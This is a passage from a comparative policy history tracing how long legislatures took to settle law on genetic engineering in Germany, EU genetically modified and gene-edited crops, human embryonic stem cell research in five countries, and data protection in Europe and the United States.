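The Act sorted work with altered organisms into four safety levels and required operators to notify the authorities or get a licence, depending on the level. Releases and the sale of products needed approval. Operators were liable for damage up to 160 million marks, even if they were not at fault. The Act also implemented two European directives of April 1990, although member states had until October 1991 to implement the one on contained work, according to Hasskarl (1994).

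Hoechst had announced its plans for the plant in the mid-1980s, but even after the Act passed, the company did not begin making insulin there until 1998. American patients had been able to buy genetically engineered insulin since the early 1980s.

### Loosening the Act

Industry and scientists soon complained that the Act involved too much paperwork and took too long to apply. In December 1993 the Bundestag amended it to shorten the time authorities had to decide, simplify the procedure for low-risk work, and remove some of the public hearings.

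There is little evidence that the Act needed changing after three and a half years because it was rushed through after the Kassel ruling. Critics had already attacked the cabinet's draft of July 1989. According to the introduction to a set of comments by Simitis, Riedel and colleagues, one of them from the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, the bill tended to restrict democratic rights in the name of precaution. Since the draft was older than the ruling, its faults can't have come from the rush that followed. Germany was also in recession in 1993, and politicians worried that biotechnology companies would invest elsewhere. The amendments moved the law in the direction industry wanted, and would probably have appealed to the government even if its predecessor had taken another year over the bill.

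In June 1990, the month the Act became law, the Bundestag's research committee commissioned a study of the scientific, legal and political disputes about biological safety. The Bundestag published the study, *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (1994), in March 1994, three months after it had relaxed the rules. Members may have seen drafts before then, but the timing was similar to that of the Danish Board's reports that came out just after parliament had decided.

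### Which law proved more settled

The German Act meets the test, because its basic scheme of safety levels, licences and approvals survived the amendments of 1993. The *Gentechnikgesetz* (2007), an amended text of the Act from seventeen years after its passage, still covers the same installations, work, releases and products. The Danish law of 1986 is a borderline case. Toft writes that Denmark relaxed its ban with a revised law in 1991, in response to the European directive on releases, so the ban lasted about five years, roughly the length the test requires. A release still needed official approval after 1991, so the basic scheme arguably survived, but approval was no longer meant to be rare, which was what had made the 1986 law important.

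The timing of the European rules, not the order of deliberation, explains this result. Denmark wrote its law four years before those rules existed and had to adjust it to fit. Germany wrote its Act when the directives were almost finished. If Germany had legislated soon after its commission reported in 1987, it would probably have had to revise its Act as well.

Neither country let lay people deliberate before the law was written. Denmark's parliament decided quickly and gave the public a chance to study the subject only afterwards, so the 1987 panel could affect research funding but not the ban. The German commission included members who could vote on a law and who knew the subject thoroughly by 1987. After the commission recommended a statute, the government took two and a half years to agree on a bill, perhaps six months longer than Denmark took to get from public debate to law. German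 legislators had enough information to act, but delays in the ministries and committees lasted about as many months as the inquiry.

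## European rules on genetically modified crops and food, 1986 to 2026

The two directives that Germany built into its Genetic Engineering Act came from a plan that the European Commission, the executive of what was then the European Community, published in November 1986. The Commission wanted common rules in place before companies had a modified crop to sell. National ministers adopted the directives in April 1990, almost six years before European shoppers could buy food from a modified plant. By 1999 several governments were refusing to approve anything more under the directives, and the European Union had to rewrite much of the law.

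### Rules for crops that nobody was selling

Few people outside the ministries followed the drafting. A European Parliament committee finished its report, *The effects of the use of biotechnology on the European farming industry* (1986), in the same month as the Commission's plan. British MPs did not debate the plan until two years later (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 November 1988 vol 140 cc812-28*, 1988). The debate began after eight in the evening, filled 17 columns, and also covered the draft rules on modified organisms and a proposal on biological agents at work. An employment minister moved the motion, which suggests the government still saw the subject largely as a matter of workplace safety, as it had in 1978.

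In 1990 the Council of the European Communities adopted two directives, sets of rules that each member state must write into its own law. *Council Directive 90/219/EEC* covered modified microbes in laboratories and factories. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* covered field trials and the sale of products containing living modified organisms, such as seeds. Ministers based the first on the treaty's environment article. They based the second on its single market article so that a product approved in one country could be sold in all of them.

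To sell a modified seed, a company applied to the authority of one member state and supplied an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. If that authority was satisfied, the Commission passed the file to the other governments, which had 60 days to object. If none did, the first authority gave its consent and the company could sell the seed throughout the Community. If one objected, the Commission put a draft decision to a committee of national officials. If the committee did not accept the draft by a qualified majority (a majority of weighted votes), it went to ministers. They could amend it only unanimously, and if they did not act within three months, the Commission adopted it. The Commission could therefore approve a product that most governments disliked, as long as at least one supported it.

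A government with good reason to think an approved product was dangerous could ban it provisionally until the Commission and the other governments ruled on the ban. The directive did not require anyone to tell shoppers that a food came from a modified crop.

### Soy, mad cow disease and the halt

On 20 March 1996 British ministers announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Two weeks later the Commission approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had altered to survive its weedkiller. American exporters mixed the beans with ordinary ones, and the first shipments arrived that autumn. A large share of processed foods contained soy, so shoppers could hardly avoid it. The BSE crisis, though unrelated to genetic engineering, gave people a reason to doubt officials who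 said a food was safe.

Opposition to the technology doesn't fully explain the reaction. From February 1996 two British supermarket chains sold tomato purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well at first. Unlike with the soy, shoppers could choose whether to buy it.

The next dispute concerned maize that the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy had altered to kill insects. Several governments objected, partly because the plants also contained a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. France alone supported approval, but ministers could block it only by a unanimous vote, so the Commission approved the maize in January 1997. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks. In April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. By 2000 six governments had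 banned at least one product that the Community had approved.

The last approval came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the Union had rules on labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. No law required this halt. The Commission could have kept approving products over governments' objections, as it had with the maize, but it stopped submitting draft approvals for a vote. It was probably too weak politically to override the governments, since all its members had resigned over a fraud scandal that March.

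Ministers revised Directive 90/219 in October 1998, the month of the last crop approval, without any comparable dispute. The directive covered laboratories and factories, and the modified organisms used there did not end up in people's food.

Specific faults in the directive seem to explain the breakdown better than the decision to legislate before the public had any reason to take part. Denmark had held a public debate and consensus conferences, yet it was one of the five governments that stopped approvals. The directive gave shoppers no label and allowed the Commission to overrule nearly every government on a question that voters cared about. Ministers might have noticed both faults in 1990 if a product had been on sale, so the timing mattered indirectly.

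### The second settlement, 2001 to 2015

The Commission had started revising Directive 90/220 before the halt. It planned to ease procedures through technical adaptation and to amend the legislation while leaving its basic structure intact (European Commission, 1996). In February 1998 it submitted its *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive amending Directive 90/220/EEC* (European Commission, 1998). Over the next three years the European Parliament and national governments turned the revision into a stricter law.

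The European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) on 12 March 2001, and member states had until 17 October 2002 to apply it. The directive limited approvals to ten years, required companies to monitor their products after sale and gave the public a right to comment on applications. The Commission held a broad public consultation on biotechnology only in autumn 2001, after the directive was adopted, according to the European Commission's *Life sciences and biotechnology* (2002).

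The new directive didn't end the halt, because the governments were still waiting for labelling rules. Two regulations of September 2003 supplied these rules and applied directly in every member state from April 2004. Regulation 1829/2003 gave the scientific assessment of modified food and animal feed to the new European Food Safety Authority. It required labels even on oil so refined that no test could find modified DNA in it, but not on meat or milk from animals fed modified feed. Regulation 1830/2003 required each business in the supply chain to pass on a record of which products were modified and to keep that record for five years. On 19 May 2004 the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn, 67 months after the previous approval.

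By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel reported in September 2006 that the halt in approvals had caused "undue delay", which broke trade rules, and that the national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether modified food was safe. Since approvals had resumed more than two years earlier, the ruling mainly increased the pressure to lift the bans. Governments resisted that pressure, and in 2005 ministers had already voted down the Commission's attempt to lift eight of the bans.

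Even under the new procedure, governments hardly ever reached the majority needed to approve or reject a product, so the Commission issued the approvals itself, mostly for imported feed. Farmers grew almost no genetically modified crops except one insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. In July 2010 the Commission proposed letting each country decide about cultivation, and Directive 2015/412 followed in March 2015. It allowed governments to ban cultivation of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Within months 17 countries, and regions of two others, had opted out. The Union had in effect made the national bans on cultivation lawful while keeping a common market in imports.

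### Britain's GM Nation debate

In July 2002, during the halt, the British government announced a public debate on whether farmers should grow modified crops commercially. It paid about £500,000 for the debate, called GM Nation?, and had an independent board under Malcolm Grant, a law professor, run it. The board held nine workshops in late 2002 to find out how ordinary people framed the subject, and based its materials on the results. The public stage lasted just over six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003. It opened with six regional meetings, and local councils and groups held more than 600 others. People returned almost 37,000 feedback forms.

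Anyone could attend, so most of those who did already cared about the subject. More than half of the forms recorded opposition to growing modified crops under any circumstances. The board had expected this bias, so it also recruited 77 people who were not strongly involved in the issue. They met twice in small groups, two weeks apart, and read about the subject in between. They became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept possible medical uses. A separate survey of the general population that summer found that opponents clearly outnumbered supporters but that many people had no settled view, so the forms reflected real opposition but overstated its strength in the country.

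The debate also ended too early. The government's scientific review came out three days after the public stage closed, and the results of its three-year farm trials came out in October, three weeks after the board had reported. The trials found less wildlife in fields of modified beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, but more in fields of modified maize.

On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected the modified beet and rape and agreed in principle to the maize, with conditions. Her decision followed the trial results almost exactly. She told MPs that there was no scientific case for the complete ban that many participants in the debate had wanted. Public opinion may have made the conditions stricter. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it because the conditions made it uneconomic. Nobody has grown a modified crop commercially in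 Britain since, probably more because of the companies' estimate of the market than because of the debate.

The process took nearly 20 months from the announcement to Beckett's decision, and the public had six weeks of that to take part. A Danish consensus conference cost about the same per head of population but was not tied to a pending decision. In Britain, ministers treated the result as background even though they had a decision to make.

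### Gene-edited plants, 2018 to 2026

The 2001 law exempted plants that breeders had altered by mutagenesis, which originally meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. From 2012 scientists could use CRISPR to cut DNA at a precise point and change a chosen stretch. In July 2018, in a case brought by a French farmers' union, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only older methods with a long safety record, and that plants made with newer methods such as CRISPR fell under the full rules on modified organisms.

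According to the European Commission, governments asked for a study in November 2019, and the Commission published it in April 2021. The Commission proposed a law on 5 July 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers vote, adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. The Parliament approved it by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

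The regulation covers plants made by new genomic techniques, meaning targeted mutagenesis and the transfer of genes between plants that could interbreed, and divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms once officials verify this. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment and an approval, and governments can ban their cultivation. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1. Bags of category 1 seed must be labelled as such, but food made from the plants need not be.

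Supporters argue that a change that could have arisen in an ordinary field needs no special control. Opponents reply that the number of changes is a poor guide to risk. Gerd Winter, the lawyer behind one of the challenges to the regulation, says in taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* that small alterations can have large effects on how a plant functions, and that pollen will carry the new traits into organic crops. Both arguments can be right, because even a harmless trait could be a problem for farmers who have promised customers that their food contains nothing modified. *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα*, from the Greek news site Dnews, criticizes Greek MEPs from the governing party for voting for the regulation, although Greece had helped lead the earlier halt.

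The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then the older rules cover gene-edited plants. Before it applies, the Commission must decide what evidence companies need to show that a plant belongs in category 1. It plans to adopt those rules in early 2028, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Two lawsuits could disrupt this schedule. The campaign site GMWatch reported on 23 September 2026, in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, that Slovakia had sued in the Court of Justice and that a group led by German organic breeders had sued in the lower General Court.

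After Brexit, England changed its gene-editing rules before the EU did, though not quickly. Ridley, in *The EU reset threatens Britain’s one clear Brexit win on gene editing*, describes advising ministers in 2021, then waiting two years for a statute and two more for working rules, which took effect on 13 November 2025. Under an agreement with the EU, Great Britain will follow the European regulation from July 2028 and revoke the English scheme on 17 October 2029, according to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026). If that happens, the English rules will have operated for less than four years.

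### When the law became settled

Europe's alarm date is no later than June 1984, when the Bundestag set up its inquiry commission. A later starting point is November 1986, when the European Commission's plan first put European rules up for discussion.

| End point | Date | Lag from June 1984 | Lag from November 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First directives adopted | April 1990 | 5 years 10 months | 3 years 5 months |
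| Deadline for national laws | October 1991 | 7 years 4 months | 4 years 11 months |
| Directive 2001/18 adopted | March 2001 | 16 years 9 months | 14 years 4 months |
| Labelling and tracing rules apply | April 2004 | 19 years 10 months | 17 years 5 months |
| National opt-outs adopted | March 2015 | 30 years 9 months | 28 years 4 months |
| Gene-editing regulation in force | July 2026 | 42 years 1 month | 39 years 8 months |
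| Gene-editing regulation applies | July 2028 | 44 years 1 month | 41 years 8 months |

A law written before its subject exists can pass the five-year test simply because nobody has needed it yet, so it is more sensible to start the five years when the law first has something to regulate. Directive 90/220 would count as settled law if the five years began in October 1991, when member states had to start applying it, because approvals did not stop until seven years later. But hardly any modified crops were on the market for most of that time, and the scheme broke down within two and a half years of the first soy approval.

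On that basis, the rules for food and feed became settled in April 2004, almost twenty years after the alarm date. The basic system of central assessment, approval and labelling has survived since then, although governments have continued to disagree under it. For cultivation, March 2015 is a better date, because until then governments still disagreed about whether a country had to allow an approved crop in its fields. The rules for gene-edited plants can't count as settled before July 2031, or July 2033 if the five years start when companies can first use them.

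## Human embryonic stem cells after 1998: one discovery, many national timetables

The European Union wrote one law on modified crops for all its members but left research on human embryos to each of them. In a House of Lords debate in January 2001, the health minister Lord Hunt said that the European Commission planned no legislation in the area (Hansard, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology*). Governments in Europe and elsewhere made their own decisions after the American biologist James Thomson announced in November 1998 that he had grown stem cells from human embryos.

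Embryonic stem cells can renew themselves and turn into almost any tissue. Researchers hoped to use them against Parkinson's disease, diabetes and spinal injuries. Scientists obtain them by taking apart an embryo five or six days old, which destroys it. Newspapers around the world reported Thomson's work at once, so November 1998 can serve as the alarm date everywhere, and the national lags can be compared directly. But the countries were not equally prepared, as some had been arguing about embryos for twenty years.

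### Britain: 26 months, five of them in Parliament

Britain already had the 1990 Act and a regulator that licensed embryo research for five purposes, all related to reproduction or inherited disease. Research on Parkinson's disease was not among them. The Act let ministers add purposes by regulations, which both Houses had to approve but could not amend. An expert group under the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, pointed this out in the Department of Health's *Stem Cell Research* (2000).

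Officials had started work before Thomson's announcement because of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists disclosed her birth in February 1997, and the regulator and a government advisory commission consulted the public on cloning from early 1998. In December 1998, a month after Thomson's announcement, they recommended adding new research purposes. Ministers took until June 1999 to reply, and then set up Donaldson's group to study the matter again. Fourteen months later, in August 2000, the group also recommended the change.

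MPs held two five-hour debates on the regulations. When one asked why there was no new Act, the health minister Yvette Cooper replied that Parliament had settled the principle in 1990 and given later parliaments the power to extend it, according to Hansard. MPs approved the regulations by 366 to 174 on 19 December 2000. Austin Smith, a stem cell researcher in Edinburgh, told Nature that he had expected a much closer result. On 22 January 2001 Lord Alton asked the Lords to wait for a select committee's report. The Lords refused by 212 to 92, but approved the regulations on the understanding that a committee would examine the subject later. The regulations took effect on 31 January.

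One of the 26 months passed before the recommendation, the government spent six considering its reply, Donaldson's group took fourteen, and Parliament took five. *Let stem cell research begin* (2001), an article on the website spiked, complained that the debate had wasted two years of research. The complaint has some merit, since Donaldson's group largely confirmed advice that ministers already had.

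Scientists also waited about another year for licences. According to *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*, a summary by the German bioethics centre DRZE, a moratorium suspended approvals until the Lords committee reported on 27 February 2002. However, Times Higher Education's *Scientists cheer embryonic stem-cell victory* (2002) reported two days later that the regulator had already granted "a handful". The committee endorsed the research, and the Progress Educational Trust found it difficult to see what the committee had added to the public debate.

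Relying on an old statute created legal uncertainty. Cooper told MPs that the 1990 Act covered embryos made by cell nuclear replacement, the technique behind Dolly, in which scientists put the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. But the Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which this technique doesn't involve. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, went to court, and on 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not govern such embryos. For a time, nothing clearly stopped anyone from trying to clone a baby in Britain. Ministers had promised a ban when the parliamentary timetable allowed, and they now got one through Parliament in 19 days, with royal assent on 4 December. According to the UK Parliament's *Stem Cell Research* (2002), the Appeal Court reversed the ruling in January 2002. A new Act in 2000 might have dealt with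 the definition if somebody had noticed the problem.

### Germany: a date written into the law

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, also from 1990, made it a crime to use a human embryo for any purpose other than preserving it, so nobody could legally derive embryonic stem cells there. The act created no licensing body and gave ministers no power to add exceptions. It did not cover the import of cells derived abroad.

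Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist in Bonn, applied to the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, to fund work on human embryonic stem cells from Israel. Hopfmann (2002) thought the Bundestag would probably not have taken up the question without Brüstle's application. The foundation put off its decision until the Bundestag had voted.

Two official German bodies studied embryonic stem cell imports at the same time. A majority of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on law and ethics in medicine, which had 13 legislators and 13 outside experts, opposed imports. The National Ethics Council, which Gerhard Schröder's government appointed in 2001, backed limited imports that December by 14 votes to 9 (Schumacher and Franke 2002, *Ein Tabu vor dem Fall?*). The Bundestag therefore had conflicting advice when it met on 30 January 2002, after two general debates the previous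 summer.

Bundestag members voted without party instructions. Some wanted no imports and others wanted few restrictions. Margot von Renesse, the Social Democrat who chaired the inquiry commission, drafted a compromise with a Christian Democrat and a Green that banned imports in principle but allowed them under narrow conditions. Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, reported that Schröder supported the compromise. It passed by 340 to 265. The Bundestag adopted the resulting Stem Cell Act on 25 April by 360 to 190, according to Lapka (2002). Researchers could import only cells derived before 1 January 2002, so that nobody would destroy an embryo to supply a German laboratory.

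Because the cut-off date was fixed, the cells that German scientists could use grew older every year. By 2008 they had access to only about 40 outdated cell lines (Stafford, *Germany liberalises law on stem cell research*, 2008). The authorities had approved 29 projects by that April, according to the biologists' association VBIO (*Position zum Stammzellgesetz*, 2008).

On 11 April 2008 the Bundestag rejected a more liberal bill by 443 to 126 (Bundestag, *Namentliche Abstimmung Nr. 1*, 2008). It then voted by 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007 (Bundestag, *Namentliche Abstimmung Nr. 3*, 2008). The sponsors stressed that this was a one-time change that kept the law's basic direction. The Act easily passes the five-year test for settled law, although the later date would eventually cause the same difficulty as the first.

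### The United States: funding rules instead of a statute

Thomson had to use private money because of the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a clause Congress had attached to its annual spending laws since January 1996. It bars federal money for creating embryos for research or for research that destroys embryos. It carries no criminal penalty and does not bind companies or privately funded laboratories. Lord Hunt told peers in 2001 that embryo research was closed to NIH but free in the American private sector.

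The clause left open whether the government could pay for research on cells that others had already taken from an embryo. Clinton administration lawyers decided in January 1999 that it could, because the cells were not embryos, and NIH issued guidelines in August 2000. On 9 August 2001, before NIH had funded any such research, President George W. Bush limited the money to cell lines that already existed.

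Bush's policy applied only to federal funding, as Auner (2002) recognised in *Entscheidung des deutschen Bundestags für den Import von embryonalen Stammzellen*. Spivak and colleagues describe it as a ban on creating new lines, but private laboratories could still derive them, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research.

Congress passed bills to widen federal funding in 2006 and 2007. Bush vetoed both, and supporters lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. President Barack Obama revoked Bush's policy in March 2009. Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells then sued, arguing that research on embryonic cells depended on destroying embryos and so broke the 1996 clause. A federal judge agreed in August 2010 and halted the funding. An appeals court suspended his order within weeks and overturned it in 2011. The Supreme Court declined to hear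 the case in January 2013, about seventeen years after the clause became law.

In those years three presidents set three different policies under the same clause. A president could act without Congress, and Bush's decision came only 33 months after Thomson's announcement. But the next president could undo it just as easily, and none of the policies set rules for private research. In the 1970s NIH had used its grants to impose safety rules on nearly everyone who worked with recombinant DNA. The stem cell rules mostly determined which researchers the government would fund, so research done without that funding had less federal oversight.

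Renewing the clause was also much easier than passing a statute, because it was part of spending laws that Congress had to pass anyway. Spivak and colleagues found that Congress had passed 22 bills touching on stem cells by August 2015, of which 15 were spending bills containing the clause. The researchers criticize the clause for interfering while the science was still uncertain, and would have preferred Congress to wait. Britain's experience suggests that waiting is not always better. Parliament legislated eight years before anyone had derived human embryonic stem cells, and its Act made the research easier to permit because it provided for a regulator and a way to add permitted research purposes.

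### Australia and Canada

Before 2002, Australian law on embryos varied by state. Victoria had legislated in 1984, while some states had no statute. In April 2002 the prime minister and the state and territory leaders agreed on a national scheme, and in December the federal parliament passed two Acts, one banning human cloning and the other allowing licensed research on spare embryos from fertility treatment.

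Parliament had required an independent review of both Acts within three years. A committee under a retired judge, John Lockhart, reported in December 2005 and recommended allowing scientists to create embryos by nuclear replacement under licence. John Howard's government did not take this up, so Senator Kay Patterson, his former health minister, introduced her own bill. The Senate passed it by 34 to 32 in November 2006, and the House of Representatives followed in December. The review probably helped Australia revise its law within four years, compared with six in Germany, by putting the subject back on the agenda.

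Canada started much earlier. The government appointed a royal commission on reproductive technologies in October 1989, and it reported in November 1993, five years before Thomson's announcement. In 1995 ministers asked doctors and researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium on some practices. They introduced a bill in 1996, but it died when the government called an election the next year. The government published another draft in 2001, and the Assisted Human Reproduction Act received royal assent in March 2004, more than ten years after the commission reported.

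The Canadian Act set up a licensing scheme as well as criminal bans. In December 2010, before the scheme had come into operation, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down much of it for intruding on provincial powers. The bans survived, including those on cloning and on keeping an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

### Why the lags differed

| Country | In place in November 1998 | First national decision on the research | Lag from November 1998 | Next major change |
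|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1990 Act and regulator | regulations in force, January 2001 | 2 years 2 months | cloning ban, December 2001 |
| Germany | 1990 Act, a criminal ban | Stem Cell Act, June 2002 | 3 years 7 months | later cut-off date, 2008 |
| Australia | some state laws | two Acts, December 2002 | 4 years 1 month | nuclear replacement allowed, 2006 |
| Canada | voluntary moratorium | Act, March 2004 | 5 years 4 months | licensing struck down, 2010 |
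| United States | 1996 funding clause | presidential funding policy, August 2001 | 2 years 9 months | policy revoked, 2009 |

The American figure does not measure the time to a statute. The United States has not yet passed one on embryonic stem cell research, so that lag is already nearly 28 years.

The best explanation for Britain's lead is that it already had a regulator. Ministers didn't have to design a system, and MPs who had accepted licensed research on infertility needed only to decide whether Parkinson's disease was as good a reason. An old statute alone isn't enough, because Germany also had one, but its 1990 Act contained no power to make exceptions. Much of Britain's speed in 2001 came from its earlier work, so the lag after 1998 understates how long it took. Britain needed eight years and four months from the appointment of the Warnock committee to get its 1990 statute, while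 Canada took fourteen years and five months from the appointment of its royal commission to its own Act.

Religious and historical divisions explain the content of the laws better than their timing. BBC News' *Germany eases law on stem cells* (2008) linked German caution to Nazi medical abuses and noted the opposition of Catholic leaders. That history probably accounts for Germany's ban on deriving cells, but Germany still legislated before Australia and Canada. Believers also did not all vote the same way. Annette Schavan, the research minister who argued for moving the date in 2008, was a Catholic. Britain had religious opponents as well, and the two bishops who voted in the Lords in January 2001 both backed Lord Alton's delay. They lost partly because Parliament had already decided the underlying question.

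The number of bodies able to block a bill explains the American case but little about the other countries. Majorities in both chambers of Congress twice voted for wider funding, and the president vetoed the bill each time. In Australia, nine governments had to agree on a national scheme, yet the law passed eight months after they did. Canada's governing party held a majority in the Commons throughout the decade after the commission reported, so a lack of votes there can't explain the delay. Ministers seem to have given the subject low priority.

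Five countries are too few to separate these causes with any confidence, and scientists, churches and patient groups in each country were watching the others. Von Renesse's compromise, for example, made sense only because laboratories abroad were already producing the cells German researchers wanted.

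## Data protection and online safety, 1970 to 2026

Data protection law, which governs how organisations collect and use information about people, began when computers were rare and people worried mainly about governments. Online safety policy came much later. Facebook already had two billion monthly users in June 2017, four months before the British government published its first consultation paper on online safety. By contrast, only a few laboratories could work with human embryonic stem cells when governments began to decide about them.

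### Government databanks, 1965 to 1974

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a national data bank that would combine federal records on computers. The House of Representatives set up a special subcommittee on invasion of privacy, and Congress held four hearings on the proposal in 1966 and 1967, according to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022). The government never built the data bank. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) traces the act to the subcommittee's 1965 hearings, so the American alarm date is 1965 or earlier.

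The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in the autumn of 1970, shortly after setting up a central computing office. The law covered only the state's own authorities. In Sweden, a government commission was already studying computers and privacy when the 1970 census set off a public argument. The commission reported in 1972, and Parliament passed the Data Act in spring 1973. The act covered companies as well as public bodies, and almost anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed a permit from a new inspection board.

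Von Brunken describes how the Swedish government appointed a commission in May 1976 to review the law because questions about registers kept coming up. Requiring a permit for each register worked when computers were few and large, but became impractical as they spread. Parliament cut back the permits in 1982 and replaced the Act in 1998. The Act easily passes the five-year test for settled law, though by the 1980s it fitted the technology badly.

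The US Congress took nine years from its first hearings on privacy to pass the Privacy Act of 1974. According to Creative Computing (1976), legislators talked about privacy without acting on it until the Watergate scandal showed that White House agents had been collecting private files on critics. By 1974, half of Americans told pollsters they felt their privacy was threatened. A Senate subcommittee held three days of hearings in June, and both chambers passed bills on 21 November. According to the encyclopedia entry *Privacy Act of 1974*, committee staff wrote the compromise instead of the usual conference of legislators because the session was nearly over. President Gerald Ford signed the act on 31 December.

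History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* argues that "Watergate-inspired" is too narrow a description of the Act. A government advisory committee had already published the Act's main principles in 1973, which supports this view. Watergate probably helped pass a bill whose content people had already worked out, much as thalidomide had done for Kefauver's drug bill.

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies only to federal records. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), from the Committee on Government Operations, describes a commission that would study private organisations' data banks and recommend any changes in the law. A commission reported in 1977, but Congress has still not passed a general privacy law for companies.

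### Britain's two committees

In Britain, backbench MPs introduced several privacy bills at the end of the 1960s, and the government responded by appointing a committee under Sir Kenneth Younger, which could examine only the private sector. The committee found no evidence that companies' computers threatened privacy at the time, according to a summary reposted by Inner Temple Library (2017). *Data protection legislation in the United Kingdom* (Warren and Dearnley, 2012) reports that it still proposed ten principles for handling personal data, which influenced statutes elsewhere in Europe.

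In December 1975 the government published a White Paper. In June 1976 a minister told MPs that the government was appointing a second committee, under Sir Norman Lindop, to prepare for a permanent authority (Hansard (1976)). The second committee also covered government computers.

| Period | What was happening | Months (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| May 1970 to July 1972 | Younger committee | 26 |
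| July 1972 to December 1975 | ministers considering its report | 41 |
| December 1975 to June 1976 | appointment of a second committee | 6 |
| June 1976 to July 1978 | Lindop committee | 25 |
| July to December 1978 | printing dispute, which The National Archives records | 4 |
| December 1978 to April 1982 | ministers considering its report | 40 |
| April 1982 to July 1984 | White Paper and two bills, the first lost at an election | 27 |

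The two committees worked for 51 of these 169 months, and ministers spent another 81 considering their reports. The Register's comment piece *Thatcher's data protection legacy* (2013) blames Margaret Thatcher's first government for treating data protection as a cost. That may explain the wait after the second report, but the wait after the first was just as long, and it fell under both Conservative and Labour ministers.

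Foreign pressure probably did more than either report to produce the Act of July 1984. In 1981 the Council of Europe opened a convention that let its members restrict transfers of personal data to countries without equivalent protection, and British companies stood to lose business. The main rights took effect only in November 1987. For most of this period few Britons owned a computer, so widespread use can't explain the delay.

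### One European law

By 1990 several European countries had data protection laws and others had none. The European Commission proposed a common directive that year, ministers and the European Parliament adopted it in October 1995, and countries had until October 1998 to write it into national law.

In January 2012 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Facebook had more than 800 million users by then. American technology companies lobbied heavily in Brussels, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In 2013 the website LobbyPlag matched some of the amendments, word for word, to papers from companies and trade associations.

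The closest thing to a shock was Edward Snowden's disclosure in June 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from internet companies. In March 2014 the Parliament backed a strong text by 621 votes to 10. National governments did not agree on their own position until June 2015, so the disclosures do not seem to have hurried them much. The Union adopted the regulation in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018, six years and four months after the proposal. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns, broke in March 2018, too late to affect the law.

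### No general American law

The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in late 2026. In a trade association's press release, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, Jones (2026) counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, four of which passed theirs that year.

Congress came closest to passing a federal privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. The bill never reached a floor vote, according to the legislation tracker Legis1. A bipartisan successor failed in 2024. Republicans introduced a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026, and it was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), a privacy specialist called the chance of passing a law before the end of the year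 "vanishingly small".

The recurring disputes are over whether individuals may sue and whether federal law should override state law. The dispute over state law also helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills in 1978. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, writes that the US Chamber of Commerce has asked for a federal statute for over a decade, as long as it sets a single national standard. Waiting has probably made agreement harder, because as more states pass their own laws, more members of Congress have a state law to protect. A lawyer told Quinlan that lawmakers from California and other states had resisted earlier bills for this reason.

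Lack of study isn't the problem either, since the Republican working group behind the 2026 bill spent 15 months on it, received more than 250 written responses and met more than 170 organisations (National Law Review, *One Nation, One Privacy Law*, 2026). But at the hearing on 3 June, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, Jan Schakowsky, complained that her party had "really not been included" (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*, 2026).

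Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so the bill will lapse in January with the old Congress. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) lists federal privacy legislation among the new majority's possible priorities, while *How A Dem-Led Congress Could Shape AI, Kids' Privacy Rules* (Grande, 2026) warns of "enduring obstacles". The case remains open, with a lag of at least 61 years from the first hearings.

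### Online safety in Britain and the European Union

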